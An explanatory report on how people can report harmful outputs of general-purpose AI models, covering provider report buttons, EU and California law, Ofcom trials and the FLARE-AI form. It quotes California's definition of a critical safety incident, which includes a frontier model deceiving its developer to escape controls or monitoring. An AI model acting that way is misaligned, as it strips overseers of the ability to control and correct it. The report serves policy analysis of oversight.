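# User reporting channels for harmful outputs of general-purpose AI models

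## What user reporting channels are and what they are for

A user reporting channel lets a person who encounters a harmful output from an AI model report it to someone who can act on it. The channel may be a button under a chatbot's answer, a web form, an email address or an office of a public authority. This report covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use for schoolwork, medical questions, programming and many other tasks. A model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the market. Providers test their models before release, and user reports are one way they learn what the models do afterwards.

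In a report, a user states that an output or action was harmful and gives at least a category or a description. A rating is a one-click judgement with no reason attached. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get limescale off her shower, and it advises her to mix bleach with an acidic descaler. She used to clean offices for a living and knows that the mixture gives off chlorine gas, so she presses the thumbs-down button. From this rating alone, the provider's staff can tell that somebody disliked the answer, but not whether it was dangerous or just dull. If the product then opens a short menu, and she picks "dangerous advice" and types a sentence about chlorine, she has filed a report.

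The report goes into a queue at the provider, where staff or software triage reports, sorting them by validity, severity and urgency. A reviewer opens this one, reads the conversation (if the form attached it), checks the chemistry, and asks the model the same question a few more times to see whether it repeats the advice. The reviewer can then close the report, write back to the woman, pass the case to the people who train the model or maintain its filters, or raise an alarm, since other users may have received the same answer. Many things can go wrong. For instance, if nobody recorded which version of the model gave the answer, the reviewer may test a newer one, get a safe reply and close a valid report.

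### Ratings, reports, notices and vulnerability disclosures

Companies also receive two other kinds of submission through similar-looking forms. In a notice of illegal content, the sender claims that a particular item breaks the law, and the service hosting it has to decide what to do about it. The descaler advice is dangerous but probably not illegal, so a notice would be the wrong form for it. An expert vulnerability disclosure comes from a researcher who has usually searched for a weakness, such as a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, and who tells the provider how to reproduce it. This practice developed in software security, and it often comes with a reward and an understanding about when the researcher may publish.

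*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. OpenAI appears twice because it has one form for reporting content and another, on the security platform Bugcrowd, for vulnerabilities. The content form accepts safety incidents and sorts them by the harm done, while the Bugcrowd form sorts reports by the type of flaw. According to the paper, only the Bugcrowd form has arrangements for sharing reports with other organisations and for public disclosure. It is not always clear which channel a problem belongs in. Several of OpenAI's options may cover the same problem, and Google defines four categories of prompt attack (input written to make a model misbehave), accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme and sends content violations elsewhere.

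The same researchers define several terms that help to classify reports. A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It need not be intentional or have hurt anyone. An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" both mean conditions that may lead to an incident, and differ mainly in that safety engineers use the first and security professionals the second. The descaler advice was a flaw from the moment the model could give it. If a user follows it and ends up in hospital, there is also an injury to report. A form that accepts only incidents in which someone got hurt would exclude the report from the woman who noticed in time, even though developers could learn from it without anyone having been injured.

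### Settling a complaint and supplying evidence

A user reporting channel has two jobs, and it can do one well while failing at the other. The first is to settle an individual complaint. The person who reports a harmful output may want a correct answer, a sign that somebody read the report, and perhaps an explanation if the provider does nothing. The second is to supply evidence about how often the model produces such output, which version it began with, which languages it appears in, and whether a recent change made it worse.

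A customer service team could send a courteous apology within the hour to a user who reports a harmful output, then delete the ticket, and the provider would have learned nothing about its model. A provider can also learn from complaints it dismisses. A reviewer may reasonably decide that one complaint is too slight to act on, but if 300 people send much the same complaint in the week after an update, those complaints are a signal, meaning a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation though not yet proof of a fault. To see that pattern, the provider has to keep the reports it dismissed and sort them under the same headings before and after the update, neither of which is needed for complaint handling.

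Handling complaints and gathering evidence also call for different reporting forms. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025 and found that people who file reports wanted them to be simple, while people who receive them wanted enough detail for triage. Most of those consulted were specialists, and the reporters among them were researchers rather than ordinary users, who presumably have even less patience for long forms. Someone judging a channel should therefore ask which job its operator measures. Average time to close a ticket, for example, is a fair measure of complaint handling but indicates very little about the evidence collected.

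### Why testing before release is not enough

User reports are needed partly because models have far more conversations with the public than in testing. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations would have about a 1% chance of finding it, but the answer would appear about 100 times across 100 million public conversations. Testers can narrow the gap by looking hardest where they expect trouble, but this only helps with dangers they have thought of.

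Longpre and colleagues argue that providers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly once businesses put a model to uses that nobody considered during development. Outside researchers and users bring knowledge of more subjects, different perspectives, independence, and the capacity to do more testing. At a meeting with providers in July 2026, the EU's AI Office similarly presented the analysis of real-world use as a complement to evaluations before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

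Providers can also look for harmful outputs without waiting for a report, through automated monitoring, in which they scan conversations using classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) and human reviewers. A classifier can run on every conversation, including those whose users wanted a dangerous answer or were content with one. But it detects only what its builders designed it to detect, and only in text. A classifier tuned to weapons and self-harm may miss advice to mix dangerous cleaning chemicals. The conversation log also usually omits what happened next, such as the user mixing the chemicals or a relative finding her. Users and bystanders can report what happened and point out that the advice was wrong. Because monitoring and user reports miss different things, a low count in one is weak evidence that the other would find few problems.

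### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

Under European law, this reasoning has become a written commitment for providers. The EU's AI Act puts additional obligations on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to meet these obligations in its safety and security chapter, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission describes it as guidance that creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations with fines since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories,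 and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The chairs and vice-chairs drafted that chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only about five to 15 providers, according to their statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial web copy.

Measure 3.5 covers user reports as part of post-market monitoring, which runs from the day a model goes on the market until its retirement. Signatories commit to gathering information relevant to whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether they must update the risk report they file with the AI Office. The measure lists eleven example methods, beginning with "collecting end-user feedback", "providing (anonymous) reporting channels" and "providing (serious) incident reporting forms". Others include bug bounties (payments for finding faults), monitoring of public forums, and privacy-preserving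 logging of the model's inputs and outputs. Samwald and colleagues thus treat user feedback and the provider's own logging as separate sources.

Measure 3.5 says monitoring has to "take into account the exemplary methods listed below". On a plain reading, a signatory that considered a reporting channel and had good grounds for relying on other methods could still comply with the Code. The brackets around "anonymous" leave anonymity open as well. The measure sets no minimum reporting rate (the share of harmful outputs met by people that leads to a report), no time limit for reading reports, and no requirement that anyone can find the form. The monitoring as a whole must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The same measure is more specific about vulnerability disclosure, for which signatories must have a public procedure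 that prevents them from delaying an outside evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases.

Measure 9.1 goes further, but only for serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure. Signatories must report these incidents to the authorities within deadlines of two to 15 days. To learn of them, signatories will consider the methods of Measure 3.5, review police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and "facilitate the reporting of relevant information" by users, companies that build on the model and other third parties. These third parties include what might be called affected non-users, people who were harmed by a model's output or action, or witnessed it, without having used the model. Signatories are to facilitate reporting by informing all these groups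 "of direct reporting channels, if available", but the text does not require them to create such channels.

These measures serve only the evidence job. Neither includes acknowledging a report, answering the sender or giving reasons for a decision, so they give a person with a complaint no procedure to use. The rationale for the evidence job is stronger than the light wording might suggest. According to one recital, information that could lead up to a serious incident "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the provider learns of the incident, and the drafters conclude that providers must track it beforehand. When a signatory reports a serious incident, it is to include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The descaler report arguably describes a near miss. If another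 user later died from the same advice, the descaler report would belong in the provider's report of that death, provided the provider had kept it.

### Notice-and-action, and how far the platform comparison holds

The complaint job has a more developed legal model in the rules for online platforms. Under *Article 16* of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, every hosting service must let any individual or entity notify it of specific items that the notifier considers illegal content. The mechanism must be electronic, easy to reach and easy to use, and must help people to send notices precise and well-founded enough to act on, including an explanation of why the item is illegal. Notice-and-action is the name for the whole procedure, in which anyone may notify the service and the service must decide what to do. (Whether the DSA applies to ChatGPT is a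 separate legal question.)

Most of the measured evidence on how reporting works comes from platforms, which have taken reports from very large numbers of people for much longer than chatbots have existed. Their posts are often public, so researchers can judge a sample themselves and compare the result with what users flagged. The DSA also requires transparency reporting, which Eduverse's *Due-diligence duties for all intermediaries and hosting services* lists beside the notice-and-action mechanism. The survey by Longpre and colleagues contains nothing comparable for AI models. It compared the design of reporting forms, not the number or quality of reports received.

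A chat differs from a public post in how many people see it. A public post may have 500 viewers. If each has a 1% chance of reporting it, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. A chat usually has one viewer, so the chance is 1%. That viewer is also the person who asked for the answer, and someone who asked for help with a crime has no reason to report getting it. The people the answer may hurt never see the conversation. There are exceptions, such as a generated image that its maker posts online or an AI agent that acts on other people's accounts, but private conversations are the usual case.

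A faulty model may give the same bad advice in 500 separate chats, and the provider can then expect about five reports. Platform reports about a single post all point to one item, but these five would contain five different passages of text, perhaps in three languages, and somebody has to recognise them as one fault. The remedy also differs, because removing a post from a platform deals with that copy, while deleting an answer from one user's chat history does not change the model, which can give the same advice to the next person who asks about limescale. Platform figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how many people use a report button and how many of them use it wrongly, but a much poorer guide to how likely a given harmful output is to come to anyone's attention.

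## Who can report, and by which route

Usually only the user sees a private chat, and how a person can report a harmful output depends on how they encountered it. Someone who uses ChatGPT through their own account can report an answer with the button under it. If the same answer comes from a shop's customer service bot, the customer may not know which company's model produced it. A person who receives a letter that a stranger forged with a chatbot has no conversation to report.

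### Account holders

For people with an account, reporting mostly begins with the rating button. According to OpenAI's help site, a ChatGPT user taps thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", and follows the prompts. A user who stops after the first tap leaves only a rating. Claude users also start a report from the thumbs-down button, according to Anthropic's *Report a Concern* (2026). Gemini users rate the answer as a bad response and can then choose a reason such as "Offensive / Unsafe" (Google, *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*). Google has also offered a separate "Report legal issue" option in the menu below a response.

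Meta has a form for reporting a source or link that Meta AI used in an answer, and separate instructions for reporting prompts that people have posted publicly. When one user described what looked like a bug, a community manager writing as MetaStoreHelp sent them to "Submit a report" under "Help & support" in the app's settings.

### People outside the conversation

Affected non-users have fewer options, and the best ones cover shared conversations. Anyone who opens a shared link to a ChatGPT conversation can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. OpenAI also has a public web form, *Report Content*, which asks for the content's web address if it has one. People who believe the content is illegal should explain why and, if possible, name the law. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* is addressed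 to any "user or member of the public" and lists a report button on shared conversations, a web form and an email address for safety issues.

Google requires people to sign in to use "Report a problem" in Gemini. Meta accepts removal requests from some people who appear in an image or video they did not make. Under Meta's *Report a photo or video that violates your privacy*, a parent can request the removal of an image of a child under 13, but teenagers aged 13 to 17 must normally make the request themselves.

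| Provider | From an answer in the app | From outside the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Thumbs down, "Select an issue", "Safety or Legal concern" | Report button on shared conversations, no sign-in; public web form |
| Anthropic | Thumbs down | Report button on shared conversations; web form; email |
| Google (Gemini) | "Bad response", then an optional reason | "Report a problem", after signing in |
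| Meta (Meta AI) | Form for a source or link in the answer | Privacy form for photos and videos |

A web address lets the provider find the conversation, which is its first task. Suppose a landlord uses a chatbot to write a fake court order and pushes it under a tenant's door. The tenant has only the paper, not a web address. She can describe the order in a web form if she guesses the right company, but the provider would have to search its logs for matching text, and it may have deleted the chat or never had it. An AI agent's attack on a business's server is easier for the provider to trace, because the business's own records may contain times and network addresses that the provider can match to an account.

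### Apps, APIs and downloaded models

A deployer usually reaches a provider's model through an API, which lets one company's software send text to another's and receive the reply. The deployer designs the app's screen, so it also decides whether to include a report button and where the reports go. Bodyswaps, whose customers practise conversations with AI avatars, puts a "!" icon beside each avatar's response and offers a list of reasons for reporting it, including "Dangerous advice". The reports go to Bodyswaps' own team, according to its *Report a Response in AI Roleplay*. The model's provider learns of a fault in such an app only if the deployer passes the report on.

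Deployers could be very good reporters because they can log the exact request and the model version, and they may see the same fault across hundreds of customers. They can also have a reason not to report a fault, since adding a line to their own instructions to the model may fix it for them but not for anyone else.

Deployers often have a less developed way to report outputs to the provider than users of the provider's own app, who can click a button. Anthropic's usage policy, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Reporting Mechanism for Harmful Outputs*, gives an email address for reporting harmful outputs, which also appears in Anthropic's developer documentation. The policy mentions the thumbs-down button and similar features only "where available". In *Just trying to help report errors*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a newcomer to the API wanted to report a wrongly refused image request.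 An error message sent him to the help site, but he found no form there, and another user explained that he had to open the support chat and paste in the request number. This is a single anecdote about an excessive refusal. A deployer with a dangerous output could still try OpenAI's public form, but an API response has no web address to enter in it.

OpenAI avoids this problem with custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build with their own instructions and can share. Because these run inside ChatGPT, people can report a single conversation or the whole GPT directly to OpenAI.

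Reporting is hardest for models with downloadable weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer. The provider then has no report button on the screen and no log of the conversation. It may be unable to tell whether the output came from its original model or from a version that somebody retrained to remove the safeguards. A valid report can help the provider improve the next release, but the provider cannot recall the copies that people already have. Realistically, it can offer only a public address for reports, ideally in the documentation distributed with the weights, and a form where reporters can state which file they ran and whether anyone had modified it.

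Outside researchers can use most of the public routes, and some have their own. Anthropic asks people to report safety issues by email, with enough detail for its staff to replicate them. It has a separate form for universal jailbreaks (techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful questions) that get a model to give information related to biological threats. A researcher who finds a way to get fraud advice would have to report it by email.

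### Anonymous, pseudonymous and confidential reporting

An anonymous report contains nothing that identifies the sender to the recipient. In a pseudonymous report, the recipient knows the sender by a lasting label, such as a case number with a password, but doesn't know who they are. In a confidential report, the recipient knows who the sender is and promises not to tell others. OpenAI promises confidentiality on its public form, where reports are "confidential to the reporter and OpenAI".

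Anonymity matters most to people who could get into trouble by reporting. An employee may have pasted a client's file into a chatbot against company rules. A teenager may not want a parent to find out what she asked. Another user's question may itself have broken the provider's rules. OpenAI can terminate accounts for violations, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*, so a user who reports that ChatGPT explained how to make a weapon also gives OpenAI evidence that he asked. Some people in that position will presumably not report the answer, even if it worried them.

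Nobody can ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions, and how much this matters depends on the report. A reviewer who has the conversation and the model version can check the descaler advice without contacting the woman who reported it, but would need to ask her questions if somebody had followed the advice and been hurt.

Anonymity also makes abuse harder to control, because 40 anonymous reports may come from 40 people or from one. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" notices and then stop processing their notices, and OpenAI may also act against unfounded notices. Neither company can apply such a rule to senders it cannot tell apart. Pseudonyms help a little, but a determined abuser can create a new one for each report.

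A report made inside a product is rarely anonymous, even if the form doesn't ask for a name, because the user has normally signed in and the provider can link the report to an account and often to an email address or a payment card. The report also includes the conversation. When someone reports a response from Gemini in Google's office software, Google adds the prompts, the response and any "context documents, emails, and other content" that Gemini used. In its notebook product, Google collects prompts, sources and uploads even when the user just gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users who report content to Mistral grant the company a worldwide right to access their input and output, according to Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?*.

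Removing the account name from a report that includes the conversation would leave whatever the user typed, which might include a child's diagnosis and the name of her school. Law Cyborg's *How to Report an Incorrect or Unhelpful Answer* describes a report button with an anonymous option, but the company's support staff can read the reported conversation. "Anonymous" there probably means that staff do not see a name, which is useful but gives less protection than many users would assume.

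Pseudonymous reporting that allows follow-up seems the best compromise for serious cases. The *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, built by the European Commission's AI Office, lets a person report without giving a name, then return to a secure inbox to follow the case and answer questions. A provider could offer users the same kind of channel if it were separate from their accounts and let them choose which parts of a conversation to attach.

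### California's public mechanism

People can also take some reports to a public authority. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to run a mechanism through which AI developers or "a member of the public" can report a critical safety incident. The office now accepts confidential submissions from both groups through an online portal, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

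The statute lists four fields for the report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A member of the public could seldom answer the last one, because internal use takes place inside the developer's company. The second may be even harder, since the definition is very narrow. A critical safety incident is one of the following:

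- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

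A frontier model is one that a developer trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Information the model outputs does not count if it is available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

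The descaler advice would not qualify even if it killed somebody, and neither would a chatbot that encouraged a suicide or one that helped a fraudster rob thousands of pensioners. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that the law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation and discrimination. A narrow definition should keep everyday complaints out of an emergency office's queue, but it also means that the people best able to recognise a qualifying incident are mostly the developer's own staff. SB 53 gives those staff more protection than it gives the public. It requires large developers to provide an internal process for certain employees to report anonymously.

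The office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, according to the section's text on Counsel Stack. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Until then, there is no official count of how many members of the public have used the portal. Even after that, the annual figures need not include reports from the public that the office has not reviewed.

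### The EU's public routes

The EU's AI Office runs three separate reporting routes under the AI Act. Any person or organisation can use one of them, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. It accepts only alleged infringements of the Act that concern AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. It doesn't cover Articles 53 to 55, which contain the obligations for general-purpose models. Complainants must give their identity and contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description. They receive a reference number, and the AI Office will tell them if the complaint is outside its remit.

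The Commission has a separate route for complaints about Articles 53 to 55. It is open to "downstream providers", the Act's term for companies that build a system on someone else's general-purpose model. Most deployers, as this report uses the word, would qualify. In *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the European Commission asks complainants to explain why they qualify and to give reasons and, where possible, documents. This route is not anonymous either, which may worry a small company that depends on the provider it wants to complain about.

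The Commission's anonymous tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, as Pingen noted in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). The Commission launched it in November 2025, but legal protection for its users began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

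An ordinary user can therefore complain about a chatbot as an AI system if the AI Office is responsible for it and the user can identify a breach of the Act. A dangerous answer is not in itself a breach. A user who suspects that the provider has neglected its duty to reduce systemic risk cannot use any of the three tools to complain about that. The user's realistic options are to write to the provider or to persuade an insider or a deployer to act.

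### Which laws require a route, and whether they cover chatbot answers

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, the first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). OpenAI has four months to comply with the additional duties. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027", while PPC Land gives it as the end of December 2026.

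The additional duties include assessing and reducing systemic risks and undergoing independent audits. They do not include notice-and-action, which Article 16 requires of hosting services of any size. The designation therefore does not settle whether someone can send a legally effective notice about a chatbot's answer.

Model outputs are difficult to fit within the definition of hosting, which means storing information "provided by, and at the request of," a user, because the model produces them. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, accept that outputs do not meet the definition. They argue that ChatGPT is nevertheless a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and custom GPTs. The argument is strong for custom GPTs, whose makers upload instructions and files for others to use. It is weaker for prompts, where Lorente and Gardhouse have to infer a request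 for storage from the fact that people value their chat history.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues for hosting on a different ground, that a chatbot's search function stores users' feedback to personalise results. Even if a court agreed, the service would be hosting the feedback, not the answer, which would still come from the model. On this reasoning, Article 16 would cover a public custom GPT whose instructions contain illegal propaganda but not an answer in an ordinary private chat. A shared conversation falls between the two, because the model wrote part of the text but the user chose to publish all of it.

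The designation may not settle which parts of ChatGPT the stricter duties cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function does not necessarily search the web, and that the Commission does not appear to have separated chat from search in its decision. They think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. That might lead the Commission to look at how OpenAI handles reports, but it would not give people who submit reports a right to a reply.

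Companies have already acted, although the legal question remains open. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* offers users an illegal-content form "pursuant to Article 16", and Inflection AI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* cites the same article for its chatbot Pi. Such a form is useful to users, but a company that offers one has not conceded that every chatbot answer falls under the law.

California's law imposes a much weaker duty, but it is not limited to illegal content. SB 53 requires developers to publish a mechanism that lets a person communicate with the company whenever they release a new frontier model, though this provision does not require anyone to read the messages. Release includes making a model available for copying or modification, so the duty covers models with downloadable weights if they are large enough. Providers also maintain forms for particular countries' online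 safety rules. Anthropic gives Australian users a complaint form and directs them to the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. OpenAI has a form for British users who believe that it is breaching the UK's Online Safety Act.

A published reporting form does not guarantee a reply. In a small test in September 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, created a ChatGPT account for a fictional 13-year-old in Dublin and used OpenAI's form to report 20 answers about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. The account received one reply in two weeks, and the reply did not identify the report it concerned, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The researchers could see only the replies, so they could not tell whether anyone at OpenAI had read the other 19 reports, and staff may have grouped the 20 reports because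 they came from one account on the same day. Article 16 requires hosting services to confirm receipt of a notice and to inform the sender of the decision, but users who report generated answers have no right to either under Article 16 if it does not cover such answers.

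## What the report form asks and how people reach it

The CCDH researchers who ran the test account went looking for OpenAI's report form, but most people who get a harmful answer are in the middle of something else, so whether they report it depends partly on whether they notice a button. The form has to give staff enough detail to investigate without asking so much that people give up.

### Where the button goes

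*Behavioural insights for online safety* (2022) describes a randomised trial that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, ran with 2,400 adults on an imitation video platform. Each person could watch six clips, of which three were neutral and three were legal but potentially harmful (a fight on a Tube train, Covid misinformation and offensive language). For one group, the report option was behind a "…" menu, and 98% of them reported none of the harmful clips, although 23% to 27% pressed "dislike" on them. Moving the option to a flag on the main bar raised the share of people who reported at least one harmful clip from 2% to 6%. Another group had the flag and was also asked, whenever they disliked or commented on a clip, if they wanted to report it. In that group, 22% reported at least one harmful clip.

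A chatbot equivalent would ask "Was this answer harmful?" after a thumbs-down. This would probably bring in more reports than ChatGPT's present menu, where the safety option is two taps further in. It would also annoy people, since most thumbs-downs presumably concern answers that are wrong or dull, and users who dismiss the same question every day will stop reading it. Ofcom's *Nudging users to report potentially harmful online content* (2023) suggests keeping such prompts for riskier content or more vulnerable users. A provider could, for example, ask only after answers about medicines, chemicals or self-harm, but it would then receive fewer reports of dangers it had not anticipated.

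The effect may well be smaller in a real product. Participants knew they were in a study and may have done what seemed expected of them, and the trial did not test what happens when people see the same prompt for months. Half the clips were potentially harmful, a much higher share than among chatbot answers. The trial produced too few mistaken reports of neutral clips to analyse, but even a very low rate of mistaken reports could fill much of a provider's queue.

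Ofcom's *Boosting users' safety online* (2023) describes a later trial, with 2,862 people, that tested teaching participants to use the platform before they browsed. An interactive tutorial, in which they practised every function including reporting, raised the share who reported a harmful clip from 4% to 23%. When the researchers told people without a tutorial to report a clip, only 41% did, and the most common reason for skipping it instead was not knowing how to report. Participants had to finish the tutorial, which few chatbot users would tolerate, but a simpler version with three static screens also increased reporting.

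### Complaint counts under Germany's NetzDG

The same design choices can distort official statistics. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), in full effect from January 2018, required large social networks to handle complaints about content that broke any of 22 criminal provisions, and to publish figures every six months. These are the totals for the first half of 2018:

| Platform | Items reported | Items removed or blocked | Removal rate |
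| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 1,704 | 362 | 21.2% |
| YouTube | about 215,000 | 58,297 | 27.1% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 28,645 | 10.8% |

YouTube's total comes from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law*, and the other figures come from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin.

Facebook reported less than a hundredth as many complaints under Germany's NetzDG law as Twitter did, probably not because its users met that much less illegal content. Facebook had put its NetzDG form on a page in its Help Center, according to its transparency report (Facebook, 2018). Critics cited by Digiday blamed the low count on Facebook's decision to keep this form separate from its ordinary reporting tool, whereas YouTube and Twitter had added the new option to tools that people already used. Germany's justice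 ministry blamed the form itself, which it considered too complicated. The law required a complaint procedure to be "easily recognisable, directly accessible and permanently available". Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, concluded that Facebook did not fully comply and that its count was therefore not conclusive. In the second half of 2018, Facebook reported 500 complaints, covering 1,048 alleged offences, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

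The removal rates give little support to the idea that a demanding form deters careless complaints. Facebook's rate was higher than Twitter's but lower than YouTube's, and YouTube removed about 160 times as many items as Facebook. The comparison is rough because the platforms carried different material. Even so, a low number of reports to an AI provider may mean that the reporting button is hard to find, so it doesn't by itself show that users meet little harm.

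### How many steps

In October 2025, the European Commission took the preliminary view under the DSA that Meta's Facebook and Instagram imposed "several unnecessary steps and additional demands" on people reporting illegal content, RTÉ reported. It also accused both services of using dark patterns, or deceptive interface designs, that it thought could be "confusing and dissuading", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Commission concluded that Meta's mechanisms for flagging and removing illegal content might be ineffective. Meta denied breaking the law, and the companies could reply before any final decision, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*.

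Cutting steps does not always bring in more reports, however. A fourth group in Ofcom's 2022 trial had the flag, the prompt and a simplified form, and 21% reported a harmful clip, about the same as with the ordinary form. Hardly anyone in the trial abandoned a report after starting it, so simplifying the form could not add many reports. It did make reports more accurate. In a follow-up exercise, 58% of people with the ordinary form reported a new clip, but only 22% chose the right category. With the simplified form, 55% reported it and 48% chose correctly.

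The German form differed because people had to find a separate page and work out which criminal provision applied. A provider can reasonably remove a step if the answer wouldn't change what staff do.

### The FLARE-AI survey and form

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and used the comparison to design their own, called FLARE-AI. The shortest form they examined, OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, has seven fields, and the longest, from the US research organisation MITRE, has 53. A form with more fields does not necessarily collect more kinds of information. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form covers 11 of the kinds the researchers looked for, while its form for reporting content has 12 to 15 fields and covers only eight.

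The survey and the consultations with 49 experts pointed to five problems:

- People cannot find the channels or tell how they work. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and the forms are often unclear about anonymity, which only three of the 12 systems allow.
- The systems accept different kinds of problem and sort them under incompatible headings.
- Forms often leave out details that staff need for triage.
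- AI developers seldom share reports, even when a competitor's model may have the same flaw.
- Only one of the 12 systems gives guidance on child sexual abuse material, which it can be a crime to possess even as evidence.

The FLARE-AI form starts with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the form stops the ordinary report and explains where to take the material instead. The other two answers determine which questions follow, so a person reporting bad medical advice doesn't have to read questions about attackers.

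The full form has up to 30 fields, six of them required: a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier presumably doesn't have to be a name or an email address. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once, which helps when companies don't share reports.

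Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI increases reporting. Security researchers tried early versions by filing flaws they had already found, and their feedback led to improvements such as an "unknown" option. Those sessions tested whether experts who had agreed to help could finish the form, so they are weak evidence of whether ordinary users would start it. Longpre and colleagues leave the effects on reporting rates and triage to future work.

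### Categories and free text

A category lets software send a report to the right team and lets staff count similar reports, but people sometimes choose the wrong one. In Ofcom's trial, participants who had the flag and prompt but the ordinary form reported 12% of the harmful clips they could have reported, but only 7% under the right category, so roughly four in ten reports were in the wrong one. Chatbot harms are often harder to categorise than a fight on a train. The descaler advice, for example, could go under "dangerous advice", "health" or "incorrect information".

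A short list of harm categories in everyday words, ending with "something else", should help users classify their reports. The reviewer should record any corrected category beside the user's choice, without overwriting it. If users keep putting the same kind of harm in the wrong category, the list needs changing, and the provider can spot this pattern only if it has kept both the user's choice and the correction.

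A free-text box lets people report what the list leaves out. The woman who reported the descaler advice needed only one sentence about chlorine to tell the reviewer what to check. But typing on a phone is tedious, and people may include private details, such as their health or their children's names. Longpre and colleagues combine menus with text boxes and put the question about impact before the description, so that it guides what people write. That probably makes descriptions more useful, though it may also push people towards the form's terms. The text box can be optional in an app that attaches the conversation, but on a public web form with nothing attached, staff can do very little without a description.

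### The conversation and permission to use it

An attached conversation gives the reviewer the exact prompt to try again and saves the user from retelling it. It can also reveal harms that build up over many messages, when the reported answer may look harmless on its own. But it reduces privacy, and a user who has told a chatbot about an affair or an illness may not report at all if the form includes the whole conversation.

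The form should therefore let the user choose to report the single answer, the answer with the messages before it, or the whole conversation. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted a better way to identify a session than asking people to type it in, such as an automatically generated link. A link lets staff open the original conversation instead of receiving another copy, as long as the provider keeps it from being deleted while the case is open.

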